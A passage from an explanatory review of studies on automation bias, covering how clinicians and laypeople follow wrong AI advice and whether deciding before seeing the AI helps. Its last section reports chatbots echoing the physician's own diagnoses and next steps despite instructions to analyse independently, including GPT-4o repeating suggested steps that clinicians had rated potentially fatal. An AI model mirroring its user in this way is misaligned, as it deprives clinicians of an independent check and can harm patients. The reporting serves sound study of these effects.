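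In all these experiments, physicians see the advice once and have to judge it on the spot. At work, doctors also see what happens to their patients, and might learn from this that the system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn this way, with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with the invented "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

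In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled hardly sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
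| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the fictitious patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, who were equally likely to benefit from the drug but received it less often.

One reason the physicians didn't notice that the drug was useless is that following the labels left them with poor evidence. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. To see that the drug didn't work, a physician had to compare the recovery rate among those few with the rate among the 23 or so who received it. Most treated patients recovered, which made the drug look effective.

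Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about each patient apart from the label, and since nobody told them that the AI was experimental, they probably assumed it had passed its tests. Trusting the label at the start was sensible, but it is worrying that 60 outcomes didn't change their minds. The experiments had no group without labels, so they can't show how well physicians would have judged the drug without them. The AI also gave its label before the physician decided, and the researchers suggest that future studies could compare this with asking physicians for an initial opinion first.

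### Checking figures and answering questions about films

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the 2,784-person experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Participants looked at tables from company reports and checked a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. They each checked ten figures, and the researchers analysed the last seven, of which four were wrong. The errors were of different kinds, and people caught some far more often than others:

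| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts as an emission figure | 31% |

The participants could catch the first two by looking at the table, but for the third they had to understand rules they had learned a few minutes earlier. They also struggled when a correct figure looked wrong. Only 21% accepted the right answer in a table that required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity. A single rate of following wrong advice would hide that they were good at checking some things and bad at checking others.

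The researchers also varied the effort needed to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to click "incorrect", while the rest also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). In signal detection terms, the extra effort seems to have shifted the response bias, c, towards acceptance without making people worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

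That is fine when only accuracy matters. It may be a problem for an organisation that employs people specifically to catch the AI's errors, and such an organisation could easily create the same effect by accident, for example by requiring a written justification whenever someone overrules the system.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures. I expect this advantage depends on the experiment's high error rate, since doubting the AI helps more when four of seven figures are wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct figures than they gain by catching errors.

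In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), all participants could also avoid a mistake by declining to answer a question. The researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. Some participants could see the model's answers and others had no AI.

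In three of the five experiments, the researchers also paid half of the participants for accuracy. These participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the results of the last two of these experiments, in which a reminder of the payments appeared with every question.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
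|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer on request (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI answer on request (843 people) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people answered almost every question but got far fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers, or never reached them, after seeing the AI's wrong ones. In an earlier experiment in the series, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

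People who could lose 10 cents asked for the AI's answer less often and got more questions right, though they still did much worse than people without AI. Beck and colleagues found no effect from pay, but they offered a 75 pence bonus only to the most accurate 10% of participants, so any one answer had very little effect on a participant's expected bonus.

The AI was wrong by design, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If it is usually right, saying "I don't know" less often might do little harm. Stronger models often answered these film questions correctly, but every model the researchers checked failed the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

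### Does experience or training protect people?

More experienced radiologists were less likely to follow wrong AI advice in both imaging experiments. In the pathology study, people with more years in the field shifted their estimates less towards the AI's, as did those who had been more confident working alone. But the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' two experiments had practised for an average of 13 and 11 years, and they made the same mistakes as anonymous internet users made in an earlier version of the task.

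The difference may be that a neuroradiologist knows what a harmless loop in a vessel looks like, while nobody has any experience of Lyndsay syndrome. If so, experience helps when it lets people work out the answer themselves. It would then help less against omission errors, where the person doesn't look at all. That would fit with Mosier's finding that more experienced pilots were more prone to omissions.

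The evidence on whether training helps is limited. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all taken the 20-hour course, and bad advice still lowered their scores. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course did nothing or prevented a larger drop. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports little success from training people about automation bias, letting them experience the system's failures or prompting them to verify its output. Some participants in such studies looked at information that contradicted the system and still made the error, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

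More accurate software does not fully solve the problem either. According to the same article, highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, so clinicians become less able to catch the failures that remain. Because training alone has done so little, researchers have turned to interventions at the moment of decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) took this approach in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, and other researchers have varied the order in which the person and the AI answer.

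### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, a physician who accepts a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis might just as easily have accepted it from a senior colleague or a referral letter, and the experiments show how people respond to bad advice in general. This objection is about whether the errors happened because the advice came from an AI, not about whether people made them.

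The experiments above can't settle this, because of what they compare wrong AI advice with:

| Study | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | The same readers with right suggestions, on other mammograms |
| Kim and colleagues | The same readers and scans without AI |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The same people and images without AI, at least two weeks earlier |
| Qazi's first trial | Other physicians with unaltered AI advice |
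| Preprint described by Hudes | AI advice that was not manipulated |
| Vinas and colleagues | Patients with the opposite label |
| Beck and colleagues | Other versions of the same AI-assisted task |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Other people without AI |

None of these studies includes a group given the same wrong advice by a person, and several also lack a group given no advice. In Qazi's first trial, one group received good advice and the other a mixture of good and bad, so the gap between their scores combines the harm of the bad advice with the loss of the good advice it replaced. Physicians with no AI might also have scored about 73%, as the mixed-advice group did. The errors would then have cancelled out the AI's benefit without making physicians less accurate than they were without it.

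People can make many mistakes without AI advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 228 physicians each made treatment decisions for four to six complicated sepsis cases. The researchers withheld the AI's advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. The physicians picked the optimal treatment in only 106 of 225 unaided decisions (47.1%). If the researchers had given wrong advice on every case and counted the errors, they would have blamed the AI for many mistakes the physicians would have made without it.

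An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to receive wrong advice from a supposed AI, the same wrong advice from a supposed human expert, or no advice. If 20% of people erred with no advice, 45% with the human's advice and 50% with the AI's, then wrong advice from any source would account for 25 points of the 30-point rise in errors with the AI, and only the remaining five would be specific to the AI. Two more groups, given correct advice from each source, would show whether people are more willing to follow an AI in general or only less able to spot its mistakes.

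Sánchez describes an experiment that attributed identical incorrect advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice impaired physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but changing the label on a single piece of advice leaves out much of what distinguishes software from a colleague. Software comments on every case in the same confident tone, and a person may gradually stop checking it, which they wouldn't do with a colleague they consult once a week.

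Omission errors are also harder to explain as the effect of false information. In Skitka's flight simulator, students with the automated aid missed many more of the events it failed to announce than students without it, even though the aid had given no false information about those events. But a colleague who says nothing can also leave the impression that there is nothing to find. To test whether the effect is specific to automation, researchers would need a group who saw a human reader's marks with the same gaps.

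The answer matters less for the human-first workflow than for a hospital thinking of replacing its AI with another radiologist. If people give too much weight to any opinion they hear before forming their own, deciding first could help whether the second opinion comes from software or from a person. But the hospital might end up with much the same errors at a higher price if the first radiologist reads the second one's opinion before looking at the scan.

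## Does deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduce automation bias?

People who decide first often follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers. They may also follow fewer of its right ones, so their final decisions don't necessarily improve. Experiments comparing the two orders have had mixed results, with some favouring deciding first, some favouring seeing the AI's answer first, and others finding no difference. Much of this variation depends on how accurate the AI was compared with the people using it.

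### Anchoring on the AI, or on oneself

According to the usual account of anchoring, people who see the AI's answer first consider whether it is correct, adjust it if it seems wrong, and stop adjusting too soon.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, see this risk in Catalonia's prisons, where officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. The system gives a rating and the official confirms or modifies it, without having to state a judgement of their own. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This agreement doesn't prove that officials anchor on the rating, because they may have good reasons for accepting most of the other ratings. But it is hard to believe that they check every one.

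People who answer first risk egocentric discounting, which means giving an adviser's opinion less weight than it deserves because they already have their own. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger introduced the term in 2000. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but usually not the adviser's, so their own answer seems better supported.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, give more reasons why people keep a first answer. People dislike abandoning work they have put effort into, and they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They also tend to feel more regret when they reverse a decision, even when reversing improves the outcome. Going back to a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

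If both mechanisms are at work, deciding first should lower the false alarm rate and the hit rate. In the earlier example, where the person was right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the AI was right in 200 of their 350 disagreements. If deciding first lowered both rates by ten percentage points, the person would avoid 15 errors but miss 20 corrections. With an AI that was right only 60% of the time, the same change would avoid 30 errors and miss 15 corrections.

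This suggests that relying less on the AI helps when the person is usually right in disagreements and hurts when the AI is usually right. This assumes that deciding first changes only how much people rely on the AI. If it also made them better at telling right advice from wrong, perhaps because they had studied the case more closely, deciding first could help even with a very accurate AI.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

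The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues is valuable because the participants were experts doing a version of their own job. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle.

Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before clicking a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise them. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image identified it.

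| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only for the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

The difference in the first row has a p-value of 0.07, below the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. With only 19 participants, the other differences are too small to be reliable, but they are in the direction the rule predicts. The AI-first group did better when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong.

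Seeing the AI's answer first gained two points when the AI was right and lost four when it was wrong, so it would be the better order unless the AI erred on more than roughly a third of the findings. The AI erred on 6% of all findings, which explains why the AI-first group did slightly better overall despite being more easily misled.

The human-first radiologists made little use of the second opinion. They revised 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those where they and the AI initially disagreed. In 47 of the revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. About 1,160 of their judgements concerned flagged findings, so seeing the flags raised the radiologists' agreement with the AI on these findings by only about four points, from roughly 61% to 65%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, showing the flags at the start raised agreement by about ten points.

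The researchers could also isolate the effect of the red triangle. The AI gave findings just above and just below the 60% threshold similar probabilities, but only those above it had a triangle. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings that the AI put between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. The human-first group reported 25% and 40%. These radiologists had made nearly all their decisions before seeing any triangles, so most of their 15-point increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The AI-first group's increase was 13 points larger, which is a reasonable estimate of the triangle's effect on that group.

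Anchoring was weak for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group reported it 67% of the time and the human-first group 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the urgent findings more carefully regardless of the AI's output. If so, deciding first helps least when people are already careful.

Deciding first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because individual radiologists' times ranged from little more than a minute per image to over six.

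The AI-first group may also have spent more time thinking about the advice. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the human-first group. The human-first radiologists often looked at the AI's output only briefly, so they may have worked quickly partly because they ignored it.

The human-first group was also less satisfied with the AI. They found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the AI-first group, and rated its help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2. Participants might behave differently in ordinary work, because the researchers chose images on which earlier radiologists had disagreed, gave no clinical history, and told participants that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment.

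### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no overall gain

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested deciding first alongside two other kinds of cognitive forcing. The 199 participants, all laypeople, saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see the suggestion.

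| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: participant chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that the forcing groups did worse on these questions, choosing the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The rule predicts such a loss because the AI was much more accurate than unaided participants.

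The figures for cognitive forcing combine the three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment can't show how much deciding first helps on its own, or whether a 30-second wait would work just as well.

The benefit also appeared to depend on how much a person enjoys mental effort, which the researchers measured with a short "need for cognition" questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. An organisation that asks staff to decide before seeing the AI's answer might therefore get the least benefit from the staff it is most worried about. People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

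Agudo and colleagues found that deciding first had less effect on final decisions. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgement with the rating off the screen. The other group gave a judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it.

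In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the human-first group judged correctly before seeing it. Only 37% of the AI-first group judged correctly after it had left the screen. This is good evidence that the rating anchored the AI-first group, but it doesn't show whether deciding first helps, because the human-first group had not yet seen the rating. When they did see it, their accuracy fell to 43%, compared with 34% for the AI-first group at the equivalent step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

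Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a correct judgement. Only ten accepted the AI's rating, so at least seven of the 17 moved to "medium" instead, and counting only the people who adopted the AI's answer would miss them.

The second experiment, with 260 people, used nine cases, and the AI got three of them wrong. This time the statements clearly favoured one verdict. While they could see the AI's rating, 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three of the cases the AI had wrong right. In this task, recording a correct judgement did little to protect people from wrong advice that arrived a moment later.

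### Doctors who did better with the AI first

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found higher accuracy when doctors saw the AI's answer first. They ran one experiment on electrocardiograms (ECGs) and another on MRI scans of the knee, both with a simulated AI. In the first, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs. Of these doctors, 21 decided first and 23 saw the AI's diagnosis first. In the second, 12 radiologists read 240 scans, half in each order. For half of the scans in each order, the AI also provided a heat map of the areas that most influenced its answer.

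| Readers | Alone | AI alone | Human-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, novices | 45% | 70% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 70% | 68% | 82% |
| Knee, less specialised, no heat map | 77% | 80% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee, more specialised, no heat map | 81% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee, less specialised, heat map | 77% | 80% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee, more specialised, heat map | 81% | 80% | 80% | 86% |

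The knee results fit the rule fairly well. The radiologists and the AI were about equally accurate, so the order should have made little difference, and it made little difference when there were no heat maps. The human-first order did worse mainly when the radiologists also saw a heat map, which made them more willing to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The AI-first advantage was statistically significant across all the scans, but with 12 radiologists, none of the comparisons between individual workflows was.

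In the ECG experiment, the AI was more accurate than the novices and slightly more accurate than the experts. The rule predicts that seeing the AI's diagnosis first would help, especially for novices, and it did. But the rule can't explain why the AI-first readers reached 82–83% with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Readers who only relied on the AI more would get closer to 70%.

Novices working alone were wrong on 55% of ECGs and the AI on 30%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 16.5%, so a novice who accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice would be right on only 83.5%. The AI-first novices almost reached that limit, and participants in the other experiments here did not come close to such a limit.

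The gap has several possible explanations. The AI's errors may have fallen on ECGs that the readers found easy, so they noticed the mistakes. Even a wrong diagnosis from the AI may have helped readers think of the right one. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, because the researchers measured unaided accuracy only among the human-first readers.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest that readers who diagnose first may hold on to their initial impression, while readers who start from the AI's suggestion use it in place of a gut reaction and spend their effort examining it. This is nearly the opposite of the argument for cognitive forcing. The experiment didn't measure how readers were thinking, so it can't show whether this happened.

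### Estimating a risk

In two experiments, estimating a probability themselves first didn't seem to make people rely less on the algorithm. Green and Chen reported the experiments in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). In one, 1,156 laypeople each judged how likely 40 defendants were to miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. In the other, 732 laypeople each judged how likely 40 borrowers were to default on a loan.

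The researchers scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An estimated 30% chance of default for a borrower who repays scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| Average score | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, initial estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
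| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best in both tasks when they decided first. Their improvement over the AI-first group was small but statistically significant. In the pretrial task, deciding first closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, compared with 46% for the AI-first group. This looks like a counterexample to the rule, since the algorithm performed better than people and relying on it less should have made their results worse.

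However, Green and Chen also found that groups whose estimates matched the algorithm's more often tended to score higher. The human-first group may have done well because they followed the algorithm more. They were no better at judging when to follow it, and their reliance on it did not increase in either task on cases where its predictions were better.

People who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's prediction got most of the benefit before they saw the prediction for that case. Their initial estimates were much better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, and almost as good as those of people who saw the prediction first. This improvement in initial estimates accounted for about two thirds of the total gain in the pretrial task and three quarters in the loan task. Making an estimate and then comparing it with the algorithm's seems to have taught people something that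 helped with the next case. If so, deciding first could be useful as training, even where the revised decision is hardly better than the first.

Deciding first also reduced racial differences in how people used the algorithm. When participants saw the algorithm's estimate first, they estimated a higher risk than the algorithm for Black defendants and a lower one for white defendants, with an average gap of 2.3 percentage points between these deviations. When they decided first, the gap was 0.6 points. Deciding first also made the algorithm's influence on estimates for the two groups more equal, but the researchers measured influence against each person's own first estimate in the human-first workflow and against other people's average estimates in the AI-first one, so the gap in deviations is the fairer comparison.

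Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, expected that people who saw an algorithm's estimate first would anchor on it. Their 531 participants predicted whether convicted offenders would be rearrested within three years. For 25 offenders, they had help from an algorithm that was right about 66% of the time. About half saw its estimate together with the offender's description, and the rest made their own predictions before seeing it.

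The researchers found no evidence of anchoring. The human-first group's final estimates were closer to the algorithm's than the AI-first group's were, and the two groups performed almost identically. That may be partly because participants weren't thinking very hard in either workflow, since their median time per case was ten seconds. A rushed first guess is unlikely to work as cognitive forcing.

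Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and calculated that an ideal decision-maker would score differently in the two workflows, given the information available in each. Similar scores therefore don't show that people used the algorithm equally well in both orders. Guo and colleagues suggest reconsidering the conclusion that the order made little difference.

People in this study moved their percentage estimates substantially towards the algorithm's, but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction to match it. That may help explain why deciding first reduces reliance in some tasks and not in others. A person can move an estimate from 40% to 50% without admitting that the first answer was wrong, but a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse a diagnosis. People may also think they are expected to change an estimate when they are asked for it again. However, this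 algorithm showed only a percentage, and the researchers think people might have changed their yes-or-no predictions more often if it had given a yes-or-no prediction too.

### How well the rule fits

The rule needs two facts about each experiment: who was the better judge, and whether deciding first actually reduced reliance on the AI.

| Experiment | Better judge alone | Did people rely on the AI less when they decided first? | Accuracy when people decided first |
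|---|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays | Probably the AI | Yes | About one point lower, not significant |
| Meals | The AI, by far | Yes, with the forcing designs pooled | No significant change |
| Criminal cases | About equal | Little or no change | No significant change on wrong advice |
| ECGs | The AI | Probably | 14 to 20 points lower |
| Knee scans | About equal | Unclear | About the same without heat maps, lower with them |
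| Pretrial and loans | The algorithm | Probably not | Slightly higher |
| Rearrest | The algorithm | No, final estimates were closer to its own | Nearly identical |

In the table, deciding first never clearly improved accuracy in a task where it reduced reliance on a better AI. Accuracy clearly improved only in Green and Chen's two tasks, where deciding first probably didn't reduce reliance on the algorithm. The rule therefore still holds, but it leaves out the training effect that improved people's first estimates in those tasks. It also depends on the first decision reducing reliance, which an organisation can't assume.

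None of these experiments tested the most obvious situation for deciding first, in which experts are clearly more accurate than the AI. The rule predicts a benefit there, but an organisation would have little reason to use such an AI except on cases where it is particularly strong.

The forcing groups in the meals experiment and the human-first radiologists resisted more of the AI's errors, but results on wrong advice alone don't show that people should decide first. AI errors were common in many of these experiments, and reducing overreliance can lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge.

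The AI in all these experiments also gave a fixed answer and could not defend it. Researchers have separately tested whether it matters if people decide before or after consulting a chatbot, which can defend or change its answer.

### Giving the evidence without a recommendation

Both workflows end with a person accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system provides evidence for and against each option the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. When it doesn't, the person has no recommendation to anchor on. Miller argues that this approach would help prevent overreliance and underreliance and would leave people in control of the decision.

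Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age, location and construction quality. For each feature, the AI calculated a "weight of evidence":

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | price range) ÷ P(feature | other price ranges)]

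Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of the rest. Excellent construction then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight would be evidence against a high price.

One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, so they didn't know which price range the evidence referred to. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, with no recommendation.

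| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, recommendation hidden | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing evidence on every option gave the best error score, a measure that also rewards people for being confident only when they are right. It greatly reduced overreliance, increased underreliance somewhat, and took no longer. Unlike deciding first, it gives people help before they finish the task.

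This is encouraging, but the AI was wrong on half of the houses, and under the rule, relying on it less should help in those conditions. If the AI were wrong on only 100 of 1,000 houses and people responded at the same rates, showing evidence on every option instead of a recommendation would avoid at most 21 of the AI's errors and lose about 60 correct answers. It would avoid fewer than 21 if some of the people who rejected the AI's price range chose the other wrong one.

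This calculation is rough because people might behave differently with a more accurate AI. The experiment also had no group that decided first and no group without AI, so it can't show whether evidence works better than deciding first, or how many of the participants who gave the AI's wrong answer would have chosen it anyway.

Even when the AI's recommendation was hidden, participants in this experiment could work it out by adding up the weights of evidence, because the AI chose the price range with the largest total. That may be one reason more than half still gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong.

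Le and colleagues then asked another 95 people to explain their answers. Those who saw the evidence on every option used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two price ranges had similar support, which a single recommendation would have hidden. One participant was torn between a low and a medium price and chose medium because the house's age counted strongly against a low price.

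For one expensive house, however, the evidence entirely favoured a medium price and was strongly against a high one, and every participant in that group chose medium. They had no recommendation to follow, but they accepted misleading evidence from the same AI. To answer correctly, they would have had to ignore that evidence and judge the price from the house's features.

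## What changes when the second opinion comes from a chatbot?

A chatbot can explain its diagnosis, criticise the physician's and answer objections. Unlike the fixed predictions in the earlier experiments, its answer can also depend on what the physician has already told it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored higher with the chatbot in either order, but when they typed in their own answers first, the chatbot tended to repeat them.

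### How the trial worked

The researchers customised GPT-4 with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to analyse each case independently, show where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Nearly all of the 70 physicians specialised in internal medicine, and 39 were residents and 31 were attendings, the senior doctors who supervise residents.

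The 27 physicians in the AI-first group completed 108 cases as follows:

1. They pasted the case into the chatbot.
2. The chatbot listed five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps.
3. They could ask it questions or have it compare its analysis with their own.
4. They wrote their answers.

The 43 physicians in the human-first group completed 146 cases:

1. They wrote their answers using conventional resources such as PubMed, Google or the medical reference site UpToDate.
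2. They pasted both the case and their answers into the chatbot.
3. The chatbot gave its own analysis, followed by the comparison.
4. They could discuss the case with it, and then kept or revised their answers.

Two physicians scored each set of answers out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for naming plausible diagnoses and giving evidence for and against them. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps.

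| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Human-first, after consulting the chatbot | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| Chatbot alone | 87% |

The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% is the human-first group's score before consulting the chatbot, so their seven-point gain compares the same physicians before and after. The chatbot's median score was 89.5%, rounded to 90% in the abstract.

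The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026) of about a third of a point per case on the four-point scale. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four.

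Physicians could plausibly do better if they see the chatbot's answer before deciding, since the chatbot alone scored 12 points higher than physicians without it. In experiments with older prediction models, people who relied less on an AI that was more accurate than they were also tended to lose accuracy.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds after deciding first, these physicians made good use of the second opinion. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases, by a total of 102 points. It fell in 12 cases, by a total of 13 points and never by more than two in a single case. Even the 14 physicians who typed nothing beyond the required input changed something. One reason may be that they could add a diagnosis to a list without reversing their first answer.

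Human-first cases took an average of 688 seconds and AI-first cases 631, a difference that could be chance. Six physicians, all in the human-first group, failed to follow the instructions on at least one case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their answers or did not start a new conversation for each case. The main analysis included these physicians. Without them, the human-first average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second gap was statistically significant. But removing people from only one group undermines the randomisation, so the larger gap is not necessarily more accurate.

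The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports the same main results, but its abstract puts the AI-first gain over conventional resources at 9.8 points instead of 9.9, and its text lists 41 attendings, which would make 80 physicians in total. The published version also describes the findings as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". They call for caution partly because the cases included the patient's history and test results, which physicians normally have to gather themselves.

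### The chatbot repeated the physician's answer

The system prompt told the chatbot to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. While running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that the chatbot's analysis often resembled what the physician had typed.

Everett and colleagues took 29 conversations each from the human-first and AI-first groups, covering the same two cases. They checked whether the diagnoses and next steps that human-first physicians had written on their own also appeared in the chatbot's analysis. The AI-first conversations show how much overlap to expect when the chatbot has not seen a physician's answer.

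| | Chatbot had seen the physician's answer | Chatbot had not |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared | 48% | 3% |
| All of the physician's next steps appeared | 52% | 24% |

The sample was small, and the researchers decided on the analysis only after noticing the pattern, but a larger test supports the finding. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the trial's cases 20 times each, with and without answers that physicians had written during the trial. GPT-4o's analyses included at least three of the physician's diagnoses 8% of the time when it had not been given the physician's answer and 79% of the time when it had.

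They also tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models gave the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often when they saw a clinician's list that included it than when they worked alone. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and added poor next steps, the models gave it 5 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

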